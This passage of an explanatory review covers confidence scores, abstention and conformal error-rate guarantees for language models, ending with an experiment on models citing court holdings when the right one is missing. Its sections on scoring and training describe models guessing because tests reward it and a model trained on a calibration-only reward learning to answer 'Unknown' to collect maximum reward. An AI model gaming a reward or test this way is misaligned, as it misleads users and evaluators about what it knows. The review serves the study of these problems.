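| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answers left after withholding the lowest 200 | about 160 of 800 | 0 of 800 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to withhold, because it gives every answer the same score. The system can only withhold 200 at random, and the error rate stays at 20%. Score B is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97% removes every error.

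Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, typically ten, weighted by the number of answers in each band. All of score B's answers fall in the top band, where average confidence is 98.2% and accuracy is 80%, so its error is 0.18. A developer choosing the score with the lower calibration error would pick A.

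Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both properties for P(True) with the open model Qwen3-14B. They recalibrated the confidence score by fitting a logistic curve on 500 questions with known answers. On TriviaQA, this lowered the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the curve rescales the confidence scores without changing their order.

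Calibration mattered when the system used a fixed confidence requirement. Averaged over requirements of 65% and 85%, the system answered 71.0% of the TriviaQA questions when it used the raw score, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. After recalibration it answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. Recalibration did not change the ranking of the answers, so a higher cutoff on the raw score would have selected the same ones. An organisation that chooses its cutoff by testing, as in methods that guarantee an error rate, therefore needs a score that ranks answers well, even if it isn't calibrated.

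### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A model can also decline to answer without any external score. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while declining earns zero, so guessing raises the average score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

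"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers use benchmark scores to compare and select models, so this marking can favour models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

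Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose *L*. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

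| Required confidence *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, and the version published in *Nature* in 2026 uses 3. The rule is Chow's from 1970 with points counted from a different zero, and some school exams have long subtracted marks for wrong answers. The paper adds the step of telling the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and decline to answer when the penalty is high. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often declines may be best for some users and one that guesses more may be best for others, so no single ranking is fair to both models.

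*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a trial of this idea on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often when the stated requirement was stricter, but at the settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know". At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

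The researchers also tried a simple agreement check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. When the questions did not say how answers would be marked, the check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the marking, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

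### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error depends on the use and the user. A false expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false weight limit for a lift. They argue that a somewhat arbitrary penalty can still make the marking fair if it is stated. Their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, and it does not cover partial answers well. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful and true reply about Kalai's birthday, but it is neither a full answer nor an abstention.

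Better search removes the need to guess only when it finds the answer. Some questions have no findable answer, and ordinary marking still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

A more serious problem is that a penalty gives a model a reason to decline but doesn't supply the probability *p*. Terven and colleagues point out that a model may not have a good estimate of its chance of being right. A model that can't tell which of its answers are doubtful can respond to a penalty only by answering less often.

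It is also hard to say how much of today's guessing comes from how answers are marked. Experiments show that training on correctness alone can produce overconfidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with several rewards and asked them to state their confidence. The reward that counted only correct answers generally produced the most overconfident models. This supports the argument when rewards are used directly in training, but a leaderboard affects training less directly, through developers' choices.

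### Rewards for honest confidence

Rewarding a model only for calibration can make it much less accurate. Under a Brier reward, a model that states confidence *c* gets −(1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. For any given answer, the model maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being correct. But a reply that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", gets the maximum reward of 0 if the stated confidence is also 0. An attempt with a 60% chance of being correct gets −0.24 on average, even when the model states 60% confidence, so training favours giving up. When Tan and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen 2.5 3B, the model ended with almost no correct answers.

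Adding one point for a correct answer fixes the problem. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which is never negative and rises with the chance of being right. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is under 50%, so giving up again scores better than an honest attempt on hard questions. The researchers tested this on questions from which they had removed some of the source documents. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 9.6% with the doubled Brier term, 20.3% with the corrected reward and 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone.

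The corrected reward is a blend of Kalai's penalties. In this blend, an answer is marked at every requirement *t* from 0 to 1, and it counts as given wherever *t* is below the stated confidence *c*. If the requirement *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² in total and a wrong one loses *c*², exactly as under the corrected reward. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that any blend with positive weights rewards both honest confidence and real attempts.

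### Tests of training models to abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models abstain, or decline to answer, on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than small ones. Reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem in writing before answering, reduced abstention performance by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it otherwise helps most.

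Some newer models are good at declining to answer when a prompt tells them to, as in the test with fictional companies. The result for reasoning models still matters because most leading models are now trained to reason. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable, even when they go on to answer an unsolvable one. If so, a probe could detect some errors that the model's reply does not reveal.

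Terven and colleagues compared training the answering model with training a separate selector. To train the answering model, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards replies that earn more reward. They rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones. For the selector, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy to predict which of the original model's answers were correct. The results below combine tests at required confidences of 65% and 85%.

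| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | Natural Questions: answered | Natural Questions: wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than P(True) and had a lower error rate. It ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779. The gain in coverage came almost entirely from the 85% requirement, where P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers. At the 65% requirement, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for P(True).

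On Natural Questions, every method scored worse than declining every question. The researchers had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and its confidence scores did not transfer well to Natural Questions. At the 65% requirement, only about 54% of the answers it released were marked right. Strict marking explains part of this result, because answers had to match a reference answer exactly. A partial human review found correct answers among those marked wrong, but correcting the marks did not bring the selector's score above zero.

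The reinforcement learning results varied too much between training runs to show that any of the tested changes helped. Terven and colleagues identify one possible obstacle in their method, which compares several replies to the same question and rewards those that do better than the others. If every reply gives an answer, the added penalty for answering applies to all of them equally and cancels out, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

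Other rewards may work better. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models directly on the area under the risk–coverage curve. This area depends on how well the model ranks its answers by confidence, as does the usefulness of a threshold. They report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than several other training methods achieve, including on types of task not used in training.

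### When a retrieved passage raises confidence

A retrieved passage can make a wrong answer look more certain on all of these scores. In the misleading-context test described earlier, an edited passage credited a song to Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. A model might spread its probability over several singers without any documents, but with this passage in the prompt it can copy Archer's name and give those tokens a high probability. If the system then computes P(True) with the same passage, that score can also be high because the false answer matches the passage. Ten repeated answers will probably all name Archer, so semantic entropy falls towards zero.

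The NOVA study tested how extra passages affect the confidence that models state. In its controlled experiment, two models got either one passage that supported the right answer or that passage plus two others. When the extra passages were irrelevant or merely on the same topic, average confidence rose, although they added no evidence. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, although the contradiction should have lowered it. Calibration worsened most in this case, with expected calibration error rising by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. Because a supporting passage was always present, the experiment did not test what happens when the only relevant passage is false.

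Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge each passage, then answer and state a confidence. The models learned to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on memory when passages conflict or none helps. The training improved expected calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and 8.0% on others. Relying on memory makes sense for general knowledge, but not for a bank's internal policy or a recently changed law.

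CalibraRL trains the answering model itself, using retrieved passages throughout. Its reward penalizes confident errors more heavily. A wrong answer with a token-probability score of 0.9 gets about −1.41, while one with a score of 0.3 gets about −1.05. The reward for abstaining depends on the results of the model's other attempts at the same question. If six of seven were wrong, abstaining gets about +0.46, and if six of seven were right, it gets about −0.46. This discourages the model from declining questions it can usually answer.

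Zhang and colleagues' method, CalibraRL, reduced expected calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two small models and three sets of questions. It was also more accurate on the questions it answered than TruthRL, an earlier method with fixed rewards, but some of this gain came from answering fewer questions. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, its accuracy was 68.7% against TruthRL's 63.5%. The published scores imply that CalibraRL answered about 39% of the questions and TruthRL about 53%, so CalibraRL gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. The improvement was clearer with Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA, where both methods answered a little under half of the questions. Accuracy there rose from 50.5% with TruthRL to 58.7% with CalibraRL, which still left about four in ten answers wrong.

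## Setting a threshold that limits the error rate

A confidence score ranks answers, but someone must still choose the minimum score for releasing an answer. Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. A simple approach is to run the system on a *calibration set* (questions with known answers, kept apart from training) and pick the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the released answers are wrong.

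A threshold chosen this way often lets through too many errors on new questions. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tried it with a 15% target on two small open models and two datasets, one of conversational questions about a passage and one of medical multiple-choice questions. They split each dataset at random into calibration and test questions 100 times, and the error rate on the test questions exceeded 15% in 61–72% of the splits, depending on the model and dataset. This happens because the loosest threshold that passes tends to be one that let through few errors in the calibration sample by chance.

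Two recent methods leave a margin for this kind of luck, using nearly the same procedure. One is from *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), and the other, called CIC, is from *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026). Both work with any confidence score and do not change the model.

### From a calibration set to a threshold

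The system answers every calibration question and scores each answer, and a person or a program marks the answers right or wrong. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the answers that would be accepted, *m*, and the errors among them, *w*. From these it calculates an upper confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the true error rate at that threshold. It keeps the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If no threshold passes, it reports that it cannot meet the target.

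The main bound in both papers is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934:

$$U = \max\{R : \Pr(\text{Binomial}(m, R) \le w) \ge \delta\}$$

The bound is the highest true error rate *R* at which a sample of *m* answers would have at least a δ probability of containing *w* or fewer errors. With δ at 5%, the bound falls below the true error rate in at most 5% of samples.

Here is an invented example with a 5% target and three candidate thresholds:

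| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Meets 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | Yes |
| Medium | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | No |
| Loose | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 4.8% | Yes |

The medium threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because a system with a true error rate of 6% could easily make only 12 errors in 300 answers. The strict threshold passes narrowly, and a fifth error would have raised its bound to 5.2%.

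Both papers also try a simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the observed error rate. It is much looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound when errors are rare. For 4 errors in 200 it gives 10.7%. Even if every accepted answer is correct, it needs at least 600 of them to certify a 5% target, while the Clopper–Pearson bound needs 59.

### Allowing for many attempts

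Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but the procedure calculates bounds for many thresholds and then picks a threshold that passes. The more thresholds it tries, the greater the chance that one passes only because its bound is too low.

COIN tests thresholds from strict to loose and accepts one only if it and every stricter one pass. In the example, it would stop at the medium threshold and keep the strict one. Suppose some thresholds on the list have true error rates above the target. COIN can end on one of these only if the strictest of them passes, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many looser thresholds follow.

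For a 5% target, the list has to start at a threshold that accepts at least 59 answers. A threshold that accepts fewer can't meet the target, so a scan that began with the single most confident answer would stop immediately. The operator should fix the list, including its starting point, before looking at which answers were wrong.

Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds on a list fixed in advance. With three thresholds, each bound can be too low at most 1.7% of the time. The strict threshold's bound then rises from 4.5% to about 5.3%, and none of the three passes.

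That correction makes each test stricter, so for their experiments Dong and Shinnou say they tested the thresholds in a fixed sequence without dividing δ. But their printed algorithm does not stop when a threshold fails. It checks every score in the calibration set and keeps the loosest one that passes, which in the example is the loose threshold. Neither their theorem nor the argument for stopping at the first failure covers this procedure. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the extra risk is far smaller than one would expect from the number of attempts. Still, the guarantee requires either stopping at the first failure or applying the correction.

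### Error rates and coverage in the tests

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy as the score. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice, and TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. They used half of each dataset for calibration and the other half for testing, and repeated the random split 100 times. These are some of the results for a 5% target with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

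| Dataset and model | Wrong with no threshold | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Splits with no passing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62.1% | 0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 0 |
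| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 23.8% | 34 |

Where CIC reliably found a threshold, the average error rate was below the target, but coverage fell sharply. Per 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the threshold for Qwen2.5 14B removed about 63 of 88 wrong answers and about 316 of 912 correct ones, or about five correct answers for each wrong one. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had no passing threshold on TriviaQA in any of the 100 splits.

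On CommonsenseQA, the procedure found a threshold for Vicuna 13B in only 14 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was above the target. This does not by itself contradict the theorem, under which finding no threshold counts as a success. When a model can barely meet the target, or can't meet it at all, the procedure tends to find a threshold only if the calibration set contains unusually few errors. Splitting one dataset in half exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a calibration half with few errors leaves more of them in the test half. An operator who kept collecting new calibration sets until one yielded a threshold would also tend to end up with a set that had unusually few errors.

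Wang and colleagues tested COIN on the same two datasets with five models, and on a set of questions about images. With Qwen2.5 14B and a 15% target, the error rate among accepted answers was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. When they used only a tenth of the data for calibration, the rates fell to 13.1% and 10.2%. A smaller calibration set gives wider bounds and so stricter thresholds, which lower coverage but still meet the target.

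The COIN paper reports the share of *correct* answers kept instead of coverage. On CommonsenseQA, COIN kept 85% at the 15% target, compared with 49% for an earlier method called conformal alignment. The task was fairly easy, because Qwen2.5 14B got only about 16.5% of the questions wrong without any threshold. The measure counts a trial as zero if its test error rate exceeded the target. The looser Hoeffding bound sets a stricter threshold, which exceeds the target in fewer trials. This may explain why it appeared to keep more correct answers than Clopper–Pearson on CommonsenseQA.

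The average error rate can be below the target even if individual thresholds often exceed it. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, Lin and Dong found that the test error rate exceeded 15% in only 1–3% of splits. The bound accepted 35–55% of answers, compared with 56–67% for the uncorrected method, which often exceeded the target. Their own method fell between the two, accepting 43–62% of answers and exceeding the target in 7–14% of splits, but its guarantee covers only the average error rate and holds only as the calibration set grows very large.

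### Removing claims from a long answer

COIN and CIC accept or withhold a whole answer, so one false sentence can cause them to withhold a page of otherwise correct text. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that removes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest. It is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use a calibration set to turn almost any score into a decision rule with a known error rate.

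The system splits each answer into separate claims and scores them. For each calibration answer, it finds the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are true. Suppose an answer has claims that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one at 0.6 is false. The cutoff has to be just above 0.6, so the true claim at 0.4 goes too. The system then sorts the cutoffs for all *n* calibration answers from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

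$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If new questions resemble the calibration questions, the probability that a filtered answer contains only true claims is at least 1 − α.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied claim filtering to a system that searches up to three times before answering. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets, using 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. An automated judge found every claim supported in 56–76% of answers before filtering and in 96–97% after filtering with a 95% target.

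But filtering kept only 4–31% of the claims and left text in only 10–51% of the answers. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no false claims. In the setting where about 10% of answers had text, filtering met its target mostly by emptying answers. There, 3–4% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim, so the published ranges imply that roughly 30–40% of the answers with text contained one. COIN and CIC avoid this problem because their error rate counts only accepted answers.

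The small calibration set makes the loss worse. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the formula gives position 30, so the worst calibration answer sets the cutoff for all answers. With fewer than 19 answers, the position is higher than the number of answers, and the method must remove everything.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that strict targets often left empty or uninformative answers, even when the model had enough reference text to answer the question. They propose reporting how many answers are not empty and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. In their tests, small models trained to check whether one text supports another scored claims as well as or better than large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

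Claims can also depend on each other. Mohri and Hashimoto check each claim separately against the truth, so filtering may keep a conclusion but remove the step that justified it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning, where such gaps matter most.

### What the guarantee means

COIN guarantees, as does CIC according to its theorem, that with δ at 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets drawn in the same way will lead either to no threshold or to one that keeps the true error rate among accepted answers within the target. The 95% is the reliability of the procedure, which is separate from the error rate allowed among the answers it releases.

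The true error rate is a long-run figure. If it is exactly 5%, a batch of 100 accepted answers will still contain more than five errors about 38% of the time. The guarantee also does not apply to each answer separately, and an answer that only just passes is usually riskier than the average suggests. In the worked example, the strict threshold accepted 200 answers with 4 errors and the medium one accepted 300 with 12. The 100 answers between the two thresholds contained 8 errors, a rate of 8%, compared with 4% for all the answers the medium threshold accepted.

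A threshold can meet its overall error target even when the error rate for one group of questions is much higher. Suppose one tenth of the accepted answers concern rare diseases and 20% of those are wrong, while 3% of the others are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.7%, which meets a 5% target. Calibrating each important group separately addresses this, but each group then needs enough calibration questions of its own.

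The guarantee also depends on how the calibration answers were marked. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, and Wang and colleagues required 0.7. Qwen2.5 14B got 8.8% of all its answers wrong under the first rule, while 19.1% of the answers that COIN accepted at a 23% target were wrong under the second. The two teams may have used different prompts and questions, but the marking rule probably explains some of the difference. Both rules measure similarity rather than truth, and a sentence with the wrong year can closely resemble one with the right year.

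Errors in marking the answers carry over into the result. If a judge misses one in five wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a system with a certified error rate of 5% could have a true rate of 6.25%. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write the answers, split them into claims and judge the claims, so their 96–97% may be too high if the model tends to accept its own errors.

A given system cannot meet every error target. When Lin and Dong lowered their target from 15% to 5%, their method found no threshold in 16–22% of splits, and on average it accepted only about a tenth of the answers. More calibration questions help if the true error rate at some threshold is below the target but the bound on it is too wide. Otherwise the organisation needs a better model, better documents or a better confidence score, or has to accept a higher error rate.

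### When the questions, documents or model change

All of these guarantees assume that calibration questions and future questions are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that a new question could just as well have been one of the calibration questions. The tests of COIN and CIC meet this assumption because they randomly split a single dataset into calibration and test questions. A system in use may violate it from the first day.

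The simplest way for a threshold to fail is for users to ask a new kind of question. *SConU* (2025) gives the example of a model that does well on health and badly on mathematics, so its uncertainty scores in one subject are a poor guide to the other. Suppose a threshold has a 3% error rate on familiar questions and 20% on a new kind. If the new kind grows to a quarter of accepted answers, the overall error rate rises to 7.25%, even though the threshold and the scores look the same as before.

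Changing the model or the documents has a similar effect, since both affect the answers and the scores. A new model version may be more accurate overall but give high scores to different mistakes. Adding an outdated protocol to a hospital's collection may make the system confidently wrong about one drug. Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee for claim filtering did not hold when the data changed or when distracting material was added. Longer conversations could also break the guarantee, because earlier questions can change what the retriever finds, as Jung and colleagues showed with the cardiology guideline.

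In *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025) present UniCR, which combines several signals, such as token probabilities, agreement between answers and support from retrieved passages, into one confidence score. It then sets a threshold by a conformal method. They claim that UniCR "remains valid under distribution shift".

Oehri and colleagues write that their guarantee holds even under extreme shift and that only coverage falls. This can't be true in general. If the new questions were all ones the model answers wrongly with high confidence, any threshold based on the old questions would accept those answers, and the error rate would be 100%. To rule this out, a method has to assume something about how the new questions differ from the old. Earlier in the same paper, they state that the guarantee requires exchangeability, and list its violation under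 "hard distribution shift" as a limitation.

The experiments do not settle whether UniCR keeps to its error target when the questions shift. The researchers held out certain subjects or recent material to imitate a shift, and report that UniCR met its target while coverage fell by 1–3 percentage points. The methods they compared it with either exceeded the target or lost 4–8 points of coverage. But they give no error rates for the shifted questions. In their main tests, which had no deliberate shift, the average error rate at a 5% target was 4.8–5.3% depending on the task, so it was already slightly above the target on some tasks. The results are some evidence that combining several signals makes a score more robust to moderate changes, which is useful but much weaker than showing that the error target holds under a shift.

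UniCR's formula for the conformal threshold, which uses only the confidence scores of wrong calibration answers, also has a problem. As printed, it sets the threshold so that about 95% of wrong answers pass when α is 5%. Presumably it was meant to let 5% of them pass. Even then, it would limit only the share of wrong answers that get released. The share of released answers that are wrong would still depend on how many correct answers pass. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 10 of them pass, the error rate among released answers is 1.3% when 790 correct answers also pass, but 9.1% when only 100 do.

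### Repairs

One fix is to check whether each new question fits the calibration set. *SConU* does this with conformal p-values, which measure how unusual the model's uncertainty on a question is compared with its uncertainty on the calibration questions. If the p-value is too low, the system treats the question as an outlier and does not apply the guarantee to it. This should catch many questions that confuse the model. It is less likely to catch confident errors, because a wrong answer with low uncertainty looks the same as an answer to an easy question.

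Oehri and colleagues suggest setting separate thresholds according to how well the retrieved passages support the answer. If the share of poorly supported answers rises, those answers still have to meet their own, stricter threshold. This handles a change in the mix of answers but not a change within a group, such as supporting passages going out of date. They also suggest dividing calibration data by date or subject to imitate the changes a system will encounter in use, which helps to the extent that someone predicts those changes correctly.

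*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) returns several candidate answers instead of one. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to decide how many answers to sample so that at least one is probably correct, then filters out the less certain ones. If even the maximum number of samples can't meet the target, the system abstains. With both stages set to a 5% risk, the combined limit is 9.75%, and on TriviaQA five models returned sets with no correct answer for 7.7–8.9% of questions. The approach suits a doctor comparing possible diagnoses better than a bank that has to send a customer one answer. Like COIN and CIC, it relies on exchangeability.

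The most dependable repair is to calibrate again with recent questions whenever the model, the prompt, the documents or the users change. A new model will give different answers from the old one, so someone has to run the new system on the calibration questions and mark its answers. This may be too much work for a document collection that changes every week, and the organisation then has a threshold that met its target for an earlier version of the system.

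## An experiment on citing court decisions when the right one is missing

A lawyer who searches for a case to support a point may get only cases that don't support it. A reliable tool would then report that none fits. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested how often models do this and whether a second model can catch the wrong citations.

American judges often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited case held. CaseHOLD, a public test set, removes that statement from a passage and lists it among four similarly worded holdings from other citations. The model has to choose the right one from the passage alone.

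Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 test questions. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer. The replacements were about as similar to the removed holdings as CaseHOLD's own wrong options are.

In one altered question, a court cites *In re Bernal* when declining to introduce a remedy that looks better only in hindsight. The holding that replaces the correct one concerns delay in raising claims and pursuing remedies. All six ordinary language models in the test chose this replacement.

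### Models that return probabilities instead of text

Demir compared those six generative models, which write their answers as text, with four *decision models*. A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Jev handles yes-or-no questions, choices from a list and scores on a scale. OpenAI, Perplexity and Liquid AI soon offered their own decision models, and Google followed in November with the service that Choi and Yu (2026) describe in *Gemini Decisions API*.

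A decision model computes the probabilities of all the options in one pass instead of generating tokens one by one. For a CaseHOLD question, it might return 0.40 for "none of these", 0.36 for holding C and 0.24 spread over the other four holdings (invented figures). The most probable answer is "none of these", but an operator can set a stricter or looser rule, such as releasing a holding only when the probability of "none of these" is below 0.10.

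Jev also returns a confidence score. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula, in which *K* is the number of options:

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Confidence ranges from 0, when the probability is spread evenly over the options, to 1, when one option has all of it. In the example above, a top probability of 0.40 among six options gives a confidence of 0.28.

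Almeida (2026) writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that TypeSafe trained Jev to give honest probabilities, whereas developers usually train chat models to give replies that people prefer or that a program can verify. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe, also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it cannot return an answer outside the list. It can still choose a holding that the cited case does not support, and it gives no reasons that a lawyer could check. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward.

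### Wrong picks and needless abstentions

The last column of this table, calculated from the published rates, adds the wrong holdings that models chose when the right one was on the list.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Wrong citations, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision models** | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
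| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| **Generative models** | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

Most of the generative models rarely abstained, which is expected if ordinary training and testing reward guessing. Jev made the fewest wrong picks when no holding was right, but it abstained on about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. When it chose a holding on those questions, it was wrong more often than Gemini. The two models therefore gave almost the same number of wrong citations over the whole test. Jev abstained needlessly on 18% of all questions, compared with 3% for Gemini.

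The first column means little on its own, because a model can get a low rate there by abstaining often. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked a holding in only 21.8% of the questions without a right one, fewer than Jev, but it also abstained on 58.1% of the questions that had one. Demir then trained one copy to imitate Jev's probabilities and another on the correct answers, using 10,000 further questions. The first copy reached 63.8% accuracy, close to Jev's 63.9%, and the second reached 74.9%. Law firms that cannot send client documents to an outside service could run such a model themselves, and those with labelled examples would do better to train it on the labels.

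The probability of "none of these" separated questions with a right holding from those without one moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.78 for Jev and 0.89 for pplx-decider. At a threshold that matched Gemini's 4.2% rate of needless abstention, pplx-decider identified 57.7% of the questions without a right holding, compared with 62.2% for Gemini. But on the original CaseHOLD questions, pplx-decider was as accurate as Gemini at about 1/55 of the cost.

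### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

A decision model is cheap enough to check every answer from a generative model. Under Demir's *agreement gate*, the system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider independently chooses the same option. Otherwise, it sends the question to a person.

Demir set aside some of the questions to tune other policies and reports results on the remaining 3,720. The gate cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%. Needless reviews, where a question was left to a person even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The gate added about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

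A wrong citation passes the gate only when both models choose the same wrong holding, which happened for about half of Gemini's errors. Unrelated errors would coincide much less often. On questions with no right holding, pplx-decider picked one 56.5% of the time, and if those picks were spread evenly over the five holdings, they would match about one in nine of Gemini's. Similar wording can evidently mislead two models from different companies in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

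The 9.4% is also a share of all questions. The published totals imply a selective risk (the error rate among the citations the system gives) of about 24% for Gemini alone and 14–16% with the gate. The gate would leave 35–41% of questions without a citation, versus about 22% for Gemini alone. Many of these questions had no right holding, so Demir does not count them as needless reviews, but someone still has to look for an authority.

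Demir also tested a *veto*, which accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none of these" exceeds a threshold. Unlike the agreement gate, it lets the operator choose how many questions go to a person.

### Weighing wrong citations against needless reviews

Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. Demir scores each policy by

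$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{needless reviews}$$

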